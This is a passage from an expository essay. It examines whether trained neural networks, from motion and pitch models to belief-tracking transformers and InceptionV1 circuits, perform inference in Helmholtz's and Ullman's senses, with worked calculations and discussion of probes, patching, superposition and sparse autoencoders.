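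The model thus represents an intermediate variable, local direction of motion, and uses it in a later step to produce the answer. This is a stage in Ullman's sense, and the wiring of real flies supports the part up to T4 and T5. The researchers added the step from there to optic flow as a decoder. A fly does not need to output a map of optic flow in the format of a computer-vision dataset, and its later cells might use T4 and T5 activity directly to steer or jump, much as the units in the collision network trigger a response.

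### Pitch and the depth of the network

Pitch perception could also be direct or inferential. A musical note with a pitch of 200 Hz contains harmonics, which are components at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, and its waveform repeats every 5 milliseconds. A listener could identify some of the harmonics, say 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz, and infer the highest frequency that they are all multiples of, or could respond directly to the repetition.

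Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, trained networks to choose among 700 pitches between 80 and 1,000 Hz. The input was the simulated activity of 100 fibres of the auditory nerve in response to 50 milliseconds of speech or music with background noise. The researchers tried 400 architectures with different numbers and sizes of layers, and tested the ten best on five classic listening experiments. These networks reproduced the main pattern of human results in all five, without training on human judgements.

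In one of these experiments, the researchers shifted every component of a sound by the same amount. If 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz become 640, 840 and 1,040 Hz, the components are still 200 Hz apart, but people hear a slightly higher pitch, and the networks' answers rose in the same way. Both routes predict this, because the new components fit multiples of about 210 Hz best, and the new waveform comes closest to repeating after about 4.8 milliseconds, which also corresponds to 210 Hz. As with time to contact, we cannot tell from the answers alone which route a perceiver takes.

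According to one long-standing theory, the brain identifies the components of a sound from the places along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, where average activity is highest. Saddler and colleagues rescaled the signals so that the average was the same at every place, without retraining the networks, and the networks' pitch judgments hardly changed. But networks trained with a simulated ear whose nerve fibres could not follow rapid vibrations judged pitch less accurately and less like people do. The networks therefore relied mainly on timing. This rules out finding the components by average activity, but the networks could still have found them from timing, because the timing of a fibre's activity also depends on which component is driving it.

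In the only one of the five studies that compared many depths, very shallow networks judged pitch badly and were less like human listeners than deeper ones. The extra layers might represent components, or they might only allow a more complicated function of the timing signals. As the shortcut solutions to step-by-step tasks showed, the number of layers does not indicate the number of steps.

### What the designs leave out

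The collision, stereo and motion networks have only one layer of trained units between the input and the output. Rideaux and Welchman chose this so that they could trace how each input led to each output. In all three networks, the output stage adds up the units' activations, with or without weights, and turns the totals into probabilities. Such a network could represent both a distance and a speed in its one layer, but it has no later layer that could divide one by the other. The design therefore rules out an inference stage of that kind.

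| Network | Input | Between input and answer | Training target | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (Zhou and colleagues) | Ready-made motion signals in four directions | One layer, up to 256 units | Hit or not | Fixed sum of the units |
| Stereo depth (Goncalves and Welchman) | Pairs of image patches | One layer, 28 types of unit | Near or far | Trained weighted sums |
| Image motion (Rideaux and Welchman) | Six frames of a sliding patch | One layer, 128 filters | One of 64 velocities | Trained weighted sums |
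| Fly motion pathways (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Video | 64 cell types, wired as in the fly | Optic flow | Separate two-layer decoder |
| Pitch (Saddler and colleagues) | Simulated auditory-nerve activity | Several layers, 400 architectures tried | One of 700 pitches | Output layer |

The success of the shallow networks still shows that a perceiver can tell a hit from a miss, or near from far, by summing the responses of tuned units, at least under the conditions of the training set. Those conditions were simple. The collision network received motion signals that a fly has to compute for itself, and MotionNet's images slid without changing shape. When Rideaux and Welchman tested MotionNet on film from a car driving through a busy street, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

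A network's training targets matter as much as its number of layers. Each of these networks had to give one kind of answer, so training did not reward representing a quantity that could serve several purposes. If the stereo network also had to report an object's size, it would need to combine the object's depth with its visual angle, and representing depth separately would become useful. Intermediate variables are therefore better sought in networks that give two answers depending on the same hidden fact.

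### Whether a network represents its viewing geometry

In *Flexible computation of object motion and depth based on viewing geometry inferred from optic flow*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one perceptual task. When a person's eyes turn to follow something, the image of the whole background slides across the retina at one speed, regardless of depth. If the person instead moves sideways while keeping their eyes on a fixed point, the images of things nearer than that point slide one way and those of things beyond it slide the other. Xu and colleagues call these two situations viewing geometries, and the same image motion has a different meaning in each.

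Suppose an object's image moves at 1 unit while the eyes turn at 10. If the eyes are only turning, the object's motion in the world is the sum of the two speeds, 11. If the person is also moving sideways and the object is stationary, the ratio of the two gives its depth, which differs from that of the fixated point by about 10% of the viewing distance. Xu and colleagues derived a single equation that covers both cases:

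ω_obj = ω_ret + (1 − (1 + d′)p′)ω_eye

The object's motion in the world is ω_obj, its motion on the retina is ω_ret, and its depth relative to the fixated point is d′. The rotation of the eye is ω_eye. A single number, p′, describes the viewing geometry. It is 0 when the eyes only turn and 1 when the person also moves sideways.

People seem to use the geometry. Xu and colleagues showed ten people an object against background dots that simulated one geometry or the other. The object's image moved identically in both cases. When the dots simulated turning eyes, people's reports of the object's direction shifted towards the direction of the simulated eye movement. When the dots also simulated sideways movement, many people attributed part of the object's horizontal motion to its depth, and most judged more consistently whether it was near or far. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

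The network has 64 recurrent units. Its three inputs are the horizontal motion of the object's image and of two background dots, one near and one far. Its two outputs are the object's horizontal motion in the world and its depth. Neither the geometry nor the eye's speed is an input. After training, the network's answers resembled people's, as expected, because Xu and colleagues had trained it directly on the perceptions their theory predicts.

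The network must respond to the geometry in some way, since the correct outputs depend on it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the geometry also modulates the units' tuning. With turning eyes, more units responded to particular sums of image speed and eye speed. With sideways movement, this pattern was weaker, as it is in recordings from area MT under roughly comparable conditions. However, they measured this tuning at the last moment of each trial, when the network has to give its answers. When the eyes are turning, the correct answer for object motion is the sum, so a unit that carried only that answer would also be tuned to the sum. The change in tuning is therefore not enough to show that the network represents the geometry as an intermediate variable.

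A linear probe would be a reasonable next step, and here it would avoid part of the readout fallacy because it would fail on a layer that merely copied the input. The two background dots move in the same direction when the eyes only turn and in opposite directions when the person also moves sideways. A weighted sum of the two speeds cannot distinguish these cases, just as a weighted sum of two binary units cannot determine whether they are equal. The probe would also have to fail on an untrained network, since 64 units with random weights might make the geometry readable by chance.

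The decisive test would be patching, in which researchers find the state that carries the geometry and copy it from a trial with sideways movement into a trial where only the eyes turn. They would leave the states that carry the object's image speed and the eye speed unchanged. In the example above, the network's answer for motion should fall from 11 to 0, and its answer for depth should become a difference of about 10%. If both answers changed in this way, the network would have one representation of the geometry that it uses for both, and a step that combines it with the two speeds. If only one answer changed, the network would more probably have learned two separate responses to the background dots.

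## Networks that track hidden states over time

The networks in the last section judged one short stimulus at a time. A single observation is often not enough to determine the right answer, which may also change before the next observation arrives. In such tasks, an ideal observer would update a belief state with every observation, where a belief state is a probability for each possible hidden state of the world. Researchers have trained networks on such tasks and compared the networks' internal states with the ideal observer's beliefs.

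### One update by hand

Suppose the world is in one of two hidden states, and an observer gives each a probability of 0.5. At each step the world produces a symbol. Symbol A has a probability of 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. If A appears, the observer multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of A in that state. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the first state and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second, so the belief in the first state rises to 0.40/0.55 = 0.727.

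The belief that the first state produced the symbol is 0.727. The world then stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9 and switches otherwise, so the belief in the first state at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The chance of an unseen switch moves this belief closer to 0.5.

If a second A appears, the same two operations change the belief from 0.682 to 0.851 and then to 0.781. The observer can forget the symbols, because the belief contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. For example, after one A, the probability of another A is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

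A hidden Markov model is a process whose hidden states change at random and produce visible symbols. It is useful for research because anyone who knows its probabilities can calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after any sequence of symbols.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. The transformers never received the hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and each state has a 0.9 probability of persisting to the next step. A belief about the three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that follow from all possible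 sequences form a fractal inside the triangle.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the transformer's 64 activations at each position in a sequence to the three probabilities, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. They fitted the probe on 20% of the sequences, and it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the outputs collapsed to a point. The outputs became more accurate as the transformer trained.

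A second process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Whether the first random bit is 0 or 1, the next bit is equally unpredictable, but the two cases lead to different predictions one step later. A network that kept only its next prediction would lose this distinction, but the transformer kept it. Distances between the beliefs read from its activations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

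Theory explains why a good predictor must keep such distinctions somewhere, but not why a linear probe can find them. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also say they did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updates.

### What attention can and cannot do

The ideal observer works recursively, calculating each belief from the one before. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, works in parallel. Each position takes a weighted sum of information from itself and all earlier positions at once, using nonnegative weights. A position in a one-layer transformer can collect information about earlier symbols but not the beliefs formed at earlier positions, because the network forms all the beliefs at the same time.

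In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in such a network instead starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, equal to the shift that symbol would cause if the observer had seen nothing else. In the two-state example, one A shifts the belief for the next step by 0.182. Each further step multiplies the shift by 0.8, the chance of staying minus the chance of switching. The table compares the resulting sums with the exact beliefs.

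| Number of A's in a row | Exact belief for the next step | Prior plus separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The last sum is not a valid probability. Adding the corrections treats each symbol as if it were the first evidence, but a second A should shift an observer's beliefs less than the first A, because the observer already leans towards the first state. In the trained networks, the feedforward layer after attention turns these sums into a close approximation of the exact beliefs.

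Piotrowski and colleagues tested the account against the weights and activations of transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The attention weights hardly depended on the symbols and shrank with distance at the predicted rate. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the sums predict. The fractal of exact beliefs, which is different, appeared only after the feedforward layer. The fit was best when the symbols were moderately informative, and the account predicted the wrong sign for the input vectors at the first two positions.

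The account also predicted that networks with one attention head would fail in some cases. If the world in the two-state example switched with a probability of 0.9, the factor would be −0.8, and an A would count as evidence for the first state now, for the second at the next step, and so on. An attention head has one set of attention weights, which cannot alternate in sign. As predicted, networks with one head learned an incomplete pattern in cases like this and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads, in which one could add what the other subtracted, learned the correct pattern.

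These networks therefore reach roughly the same beliefs as the ideal observer, but they skip the chain of intermediate states that the observer works through. Transformers that learn shortcuts for tracking a light switch also skip intermediate states.

### Whether deeper transformers update step by step

A transformer with many layers could pass a belief from one position to the next. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, argue that training produces something like this. They made a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols for every sequence and wrote its probabilities at the start, so that memorising particular models would not help. They then compared the uncertainty of the network's answers, in bits, with the uncertainty given by an exact calculation.

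On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, a nine-layer transformer was off by an average of 0.000075 bits. A feedforward network of the same size without attention was off by about 0.41 bits. The transformer's error was 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, with no jump where the training length ended. Agarwal and colleagues overstate their case when they take this as strong evidence for a recursive method that works at any position. The error at 50 steps is nearly 400 times the error at 20, and a network that recalculated each belief from the whole sequence might also get worse gradually. They also describe the training target inconsistently, as the next symbol in one place and the hidden state in another. If it was the hidden state, the belief was the required answer and not an intermediate variable.

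The evidence about the layers comes mainly from another task, in which the network sees examples from a secret one-to-one mapping of 20 items and has to predict the next output. Each example rules out one possible output. In later layers, attention focused increasingly on the remaining possibilities, and removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. The network seems to work in stages here, but these stages run from layer to layer at one moment, so they do not show that the network starts from its belief after the fifth example when it updates on the sixth.

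In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) asked whether transformers can also weigh one kind of rule against another. Their mappings of 16 symbols were either rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap round at 16, or arbitrary one-to-one mappings, and the two kinds had equal prior probability. The first example fits both kinds equally well. If the second example fits the same rotation as the first, its probability is 1 under a rotation and 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping, so the posterior probability of a rotation is 15/16, or about 0.94.

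When the symbols were ordinary numbers, the network's uncertainty came within 0.12 bits of the ideal. The error rose to 1.28 bits when Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols at random for each sequence and supplied a key, and the network had not learned to tell the two kinds apart. Relabelling makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. The network did succeed with relabelled symbols when the rule needed no arithmetic, such as mappings that return every symbol to itself when applied twice. It thus gave nearly Bayesian answers only when it had learned to compute the relevant evidence, and it had no general method for comparing hypotheses.

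### A network that learns when to act

A recurrent network must store information about the past in its own state, which makes it a more natural candidate for step-by-step updating. Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, studied mice and recurrent networks on the same task. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and becomes safe at a random time. At every step the animal or network receives a "go" or a "no-go" signal. The signal is always "go" in the safe state, but in the unsafe state it is "go" with probability θ, which stays fixed for a block of trials and then changes without warning. Acting in the safe state earns a reward, and acting too early ends the trial without one.

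The right number of go signals to wait for depends on θ. Suppose the unsafe state turns safe with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a no-go signal has just shown that the state is unsafe. If θ is 0.3, one go signal raises the probability of safety to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27, and a second raises it to 0.64. If θ is 0.7, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.29.

Because the observer does not know θ, a long run of go signals could mean either that the state has become safe or that the signals have become unreliable. A no-go signal then rules out the first explanation, so all the preceding go signals were misleading. An ideal observer therefore raises its estimate of θ after a no-go signal that ends a long run, even though that signal is not itself misleading.

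Trained mice waited longer when θ was higher, and they adjusted in the first trial after a change, before they could have learned from any reward or failure. Mice new to the changes did not adjust in the first trial. Schwarcz and colleagues then trained networks of 100 LSTM units, which are recurrent units that can hold information over many steps. The networks received the signals and their own previous actions and rewards, and learned only from reward. They came close to the ideal observer's reward rate and also adjusted in the first trial.

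The largest component of the network's activity, which explained 64% of the variance, followed the ideal observer's decision variable, which is the probability of safety minus the threshold for acting. The second largest followed θ. Like the ideal estimate of θ, it changed little during a run of go signals and rose after the no-go signal that ended the run. A simpler model that keeps a running average of the signals does the opposite, because each go signal raises its estimate of θ and each no-go signal lowers it. A linear readout recovered the ideal decision variable from the network almost perfectly (R² = 0.993) and the simpler model's variable less well (0.84).

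The rise after a no-go signal is a sign that rival explanations compete in the network, as they would in a static network if evidence for a shadow lowered its estimate of dark paint. This sign is more convincing because the network was not required to report θ, although the experiments read its activity without altering it.

### Beliefs in networks that have learned nothing

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* that forming beliefs first is only one way to predict reward when the state is hidden, and not the one that scales best to complex environments. Schwarcz and colleagues discuss an earlier study of reward prediction in which a linear readout could recover beliefs even from untrained recurrent networks. To test whether this held in their own task, they left the input and recurrent weights random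 and trained only the output connections.

A readout from random recurrent networks identified the state correctly 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained networks, and recovered θ with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.92. But the random networks earned little reward, and they waited less time when θ was higher, although they should have waited longer. A random recurrent network keeps a fading trace of recent signals, and the correct belief also depends mostly on recent signals, so a probe can decode the belief from the trace.

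The trace no longer distinguished one context from another after several go signals in a row, which is when the network has to decide. Supplying θ as an extra input made the average waiting times rise with θ, but they varied too much from trial to trial. A single leaky running sum explained 99% of the variance in the untrained networks' output but only 74% in the trained ones. Training therefore changed how the network used its past, though this barely affected an overall decoding score.

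*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the same result for two-layer transformers trained on four-state hidden Markov models whose symbols were highly, moderately or barely informative. In all three conditions, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs from an untrained transformer about as accurately as from a trained one. A readout that used only the last four symbols did at least as well.

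This weakens the argument from belief geometry, because a probe that succeeds on an untrained network has found something that training did not put there. The argument still has some support, since the readings in Shai and colleagues' experiment improved during training, so the learned weights contributed something. The results may differ because of how long the past matters. The states in Mess3 persist with a probability of 0.9, whereas those in X's model persist with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.7, so a few recent symbols determine more of the belief in X's model. When a belief depends mostly on recent symbols, decoding it is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

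### Changing the belief

X replaced a trained network's activations at one position with the average activations for a chosen hidden state, then compared the network's prediction with that state's symbol probabilities. With highly informative symbols, the gap between them fell from 0.785 to 0.323. Patching in the average for the wrong state raised it to 0.938. With barely informative symbols, the right and wrong averages left almost the same gap (0.0223 and 0.0228), so the network did not have a distinct internal state for each hidden state that a patch could select.

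*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives the most direct test of a belief's role, using a hidden cause that does not change over time. The cause is + or − with equal probability, and each of two effects has the same sign as the cause with a probability of, for example, 0.8. The network sees the signs of the cause and both effects in random order and learns to predict the next one. After one + effect, the belief that the cause is + should be 0.8, and the probability that the other effect is + should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two + effects, the belief should rise to 0.94.

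Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers and found one direction in the activations that carries the belief. After attention, the value along this direction reflects only which way the evidence points, so it is the same for one + effect as for two. A later rescaling step then multiplies the belief according to how many effects have appeared. The networks also generalized fairly well to a combination withheld from training, in which the cause comes after both effects in one family of symbols, though they gave two agreeing effects somewhat too little weight.

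They then pushed the activations along the belief direction and recorded two predictions. If the push lowers the belief in a + cause from 0.8 to 0.2, the probability of a + for the other effect should fall from 0.68 to 0.32. The two predictions moved together almost as Bayes' rule requires, most closely when the effects were most reliable. One internal state therefore controlled both predictions in the right proportions. Patching the viewing geometry in the network of Xu and colleagues would have to produce the same result.

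In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found a direction in the activations of several language models that tracks how uncertain the next prediction is. Removing it from one layer of a small model disrupted the pattern in that layer but did not damage the model's nearly Bayesian behaviour in proportion. They concluded that uncertainty can be read well from this direction, but that the model's calculation does not depend on it alone.

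### In which senses these networks infer

All these networks estimate something hidden, so they infer in the broadest sense. The small transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues and of Mohammadpour and Franke also have the meaningful intermediate steps that Ullman's sense of inference requires. A provisional belief is present after attention, and a later operation corrects or scales it.

Drawing a conclusion from premises is more demanding, because the network has to use its old belief as a premise for the new one. Researchers could test this in the two-state example by changing the network's belief after the first A from 0.682 to 0.318. If the network builds on its old belief, its belief after a second A should be 0.554. If it recalculates from the symbols, the result should still be 0.851. A one-layer transformer must give 0.851. In an LSTM, some part of the old state must affect the new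 belief, but it might not be the part that a probe reads as the old belief. X measured the effect of its patches only on the prediction at the same position, so the question remains open for deeper transformers.

Whether these networks weigh evidence against a prior depends on whether the assumptions are built into the network or supplied with each input. In the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, the assumption that states persist exists only as the rate at which attention weights fall off with distance. This rate is the same for every input, and the network has no separate representation of the assumption, so it is a bias of the kind Orlandi describes. With the hidden Markov models of Agarwal and colleagues, each sequence comes with its own probabilities, which the network has to combine with the symbols. The probabilities and symbols correspond to the premises of Helmholtz's syllogism,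 a general rule and a new observation, although the experiments do not show in what form the network holds the rule.

There is least evidence that any of these networks inverts a generative model. A network that predicts the next symbol does contain part of such a model, since it turns a belief of 0.682 into a probability of 0.641 for A. The ideal observer uses that probability again when the second A arrives, dividing 0.682 × 0.8 by 0.641 to get an updated belief of 0.851. The one-layer transformers calculate the prediction last, and no connection brings it back to correct the belief, so they are a case of amortised inference.

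## Units and circuits in image-recognition networks

Networks that classify photographs have more layers than most of the networks discussed so far, and researchers can give plain names to many of their units, such as "curve", "wheel" or "dog head". A network that detects wheels and windows first and then a car seems to draw a conclusion from premises, much as Helmholtz described. But the wheel and window units could also be parts of one complicated filter, a fixed pattern of weights that responds to cars.

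The best-studied case is InceptionV1, a network introduced by Google in 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its units one at a time. They collected the photographs that activated a unit most, generated artificial images that activated it even more, and read the weights connecting it to units in the previous layer. They called a group of units and the weights between them a circuit. Each kind of unit has a copy at every position in the image, so a later unit can have different weights for wheels at the top and bottom of its view.

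### Curves from lines

Each of InceptionV1's curve detectors responds to curves of one orientation. Most of its input comes from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights are positive where a line would lie along the preferred curve, and negative for curves that bend the other way.

Suppose a simplified arch detector looks at three places. Its weights are +1 for a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right, and −1 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. Its constant is −1.5. An arch produces 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A cup, an upside-down arch, produces −1 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the activation is zero. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues understood the real circuit well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand.

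Without a threshold, the line detectors would be only components of a filter. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a single template applied to the pixels could replace both layers. The threshold makes the intermediate units useful. For example, one line unit can respond to a light line on a dark background and another to a dark line on a light one. A curve unit that adds their outputs responds to both kinds of line, which a single template cannot do because reversing light and dark reverses the sign of its total.

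This is still not a strong case for treating the lines as premises. Researchers can identify the lines separately, as Hatfield's standard for an inference requires, but the rule that these lines make up an arch exists only in the weights. The curve detector adds up its evidence in the same way for every image, so "complicated filter" adequately describes the circuit.

### Cars from windows, wheels and bodywork

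The car detector, several layers later, looks more like Helmholtz's syllogism. It receives input from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows excite it at the top of its receptive field and inhibit it at the bottom, and wheels do the reverse.

Suppose the body contributes +1 anywhere, each of the other two parts contributes +1 in the right place and −1 in the wrong place, and the constant is −1.5. An ordinary car gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the unit does not activate. The unit's response depends on both the parts and their arrangement, and a person would cite each part as a reason for thinking the object is a car.

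The calculation fits the sense of inference as weighing evidence. If the parts provide independent evidence, their contributions act like log likelihoods and the constant acts like a fixed prior, as in the motion network of Rideaux and Welchman.

A car with hidden wheels would distinguish this account from a more demanding one. Suppose a hedge covers one car's wheels, and a photo editor has replaced another's with bare road. A perceiver that used a model of how scenes produce images would treat only the bare road as evidence against a car, because a hedge hides wheels whether or not they are there. The simplified unit gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in both cases. For the real network to tell the two cases apart, another unit would have to detect the hedge and change how much the missing wheels count.

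InceptionV1 also has no connections from later layers to earlier ones. A round patch may look like a wheel only because there are two windows above it, but the car detector cannot strengthen the earlier wheel unit's response. A later layer could represent the wheel again using the car detector's output, which would be good evidence of an inference stage.

### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirror-image pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing ones. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers. Both excite a later unit, which responds to a dog's head facing either way. This unit takes its two inputs from slightly different positions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

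The dog circuit's fixed rule of "one answer at a time" is correct for every image because a dog's head cannot face both ways at once. If the evidence is 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right, and each pathway subtracts half of the other's value, the results are 0.7 and 0.1. This inhibition resembles the competition between rival explanations that would be a sign of an inverted generative model, but it never has to depend on the evidence, as it would in a network that distinguishes shadow from dark paint.

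The step that joins the pathways works like an argument by cases: the head faces left or right, and either way it is a dog's head. The network also uses direction to determine where to check for the snout. To test whether direction is an intermediate variable, researchers could patch the left-facing signal into the run for a right-facing head. If it is, the later unit should check for the snout in the wrong place. If the unit's response only rose or fell by a fixed amount, direction would be one more component of a filter.

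### More features than units

Olah and colleagues expected the layer after the car detector to contain a cleaner car detector. Instead, the car detector's strongest connections went to units that seemed to detect mainly dogs. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units and that later units could read it back out. In this kind of storage, called superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The idea shaped the next six years of research. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks.

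The smallest example has two units and three features. The units' activations give a point on a plane, and the features can have directions 120 degrees apart. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction. A feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

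| Active features, each of strength 1 | Readings | After a threshold removes negatives |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the threshold removes the interference. With two, each active feature has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, so recovering the true strengths takes another step. One method is to compare the three readings, subtract the smallest from all of them, and multiply by ⅔. This turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0) and also gives the right answer when only one feature is active.

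When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is active. Adding the same amount to all three strengths never moves the point, so (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) are indistinguishable. Helmholtz thought retinal images were ambiguous in the same way. A reader of the layer can resolve the ambiguity only by assuming that few features are active at once, which works like a prior.

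Superposition therefore creates a small inverse problem inside the network, though the network may not need to solve it. If a later unit only has to detect whether the first feature is present, and at most two features are ever active, a threshold at 0.25 always works, because the reading is 1 or 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 or less when it is absent. The network has to solve the inverse problem only for a task that depends on the feature's exact strength.

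### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who believed that networks store features in superposition wanted a way to separate them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on a layer's activations. From the layer's state h it calculates a list of feature activations f, usually much longer than h, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = max(0, E(h − b) + c)

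ĥ = Df + b

Here E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises activity, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each state from few features. The penalty also makes estimates too low. If a single feature has a true strength of 1 and an estimated strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9.

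The second equation is a generative model of the layer's state, and the penalty corresponds to a prior that favours little activity. The best f for a given state is therefore its most probable explanation. The first equation, the encoder, only approximates that explanation in one pass, so a sparse autoencoder performs amortised inference.

The three-feature example shows why one pass can fail to recover features exactly. The encoder computes one weighted sum for each feature and applies one threshold. To recover the first feature exactly, it would have to output 1 when that feature is active alone, with the second, and with the third. Because the three directions cancel, the states for the two pairs add up to the state for the first feature alone. If all three states have the same weighted sum s, then s + s = s, so s is 0. In two dimensions this forces the weights to be zero, and the unit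 outputs 1 even when the feature is absent.

An iterative method succeeds by starting from the thresholded readings (0.5, 0.5, 0) and repeatedly correcting each reading for the interference that the other estimates would cause. The first two estimates become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.9375, approaching 1, while the third stays at zero.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) gave a general proof that the standard encoder cannot recover features accurately even in cases where accurate recovery is possible. In their experiments, more elaborate encoders did better with little extra computation. In these cases the researchers' tool performs the inference, and its need for extra steps to recover a feature exactly does not show that the network takes those steps.

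Sparse autoencoders also find describable features in transformers with random weights. The usual overall scores often cannot distinguish these features from ones that reflect learned computation. This may be because the input text already contains many overlapping features, which a random network passes on. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the data rather than learned computation. Similarly, a probe can decode beliefs from an untrained recurrent network.

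### The cat-and-car neuron

One InceptionV1 neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes it as active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated features because they rarely occur at the same time.

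According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons can also mix features without superposition, for instance when the features have separate directions that do not line up with individual neurons. The two units that carried a + b and a − b in the earlier example of time to contact and brightness did this. Each unit mixed the two variables, but there were as many dimensions as variables.

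In October 2026, Cammarata rejected the interpretation he had helped to establish in an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the neuron responds to a V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new reading because they include objects that are neither cats nor cars, though cat legs fit it less obviously. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron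 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit. If the network had encoded the car across dog units, some later unit should use their combined activity, and he says that none does. If he is right, that activity would not represent a car. Cammarata also reports, in a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, that more than a hundred InceptionV1 units detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the supposed dog units are among them, a connection from the car detector would not be surprising.

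The strongest evidence against superposition in this network comes from retrained versions of it. Cammarata originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network has one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

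Interpreting the neuron as a V-shape detector matters to the question of inference because it changes how we describe the input to later layers. If the neuron means "V-shaped contour", one later unit can combine it with fur to detect a cat, and another can combine it with wheels to detect a car, which sounds like reasoning from a shared premise. If the neuron means "cat or car", the same two units use fur or wheels to determine which is present. The weights are identical under both descriptions, so renaming the neuron cannot by itself show that the network is inferring rather than filtering.

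### Counting neurons in language models

Cammarata's essay makes a larger claim about language models. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in such models. Counting neurons instead of poles could give a lower figure. If 18 of the 20 poles of ten neurons have one main job, as few as eight neurons may have one main job at each pole, and each of those may still have two jobs, one per pole.

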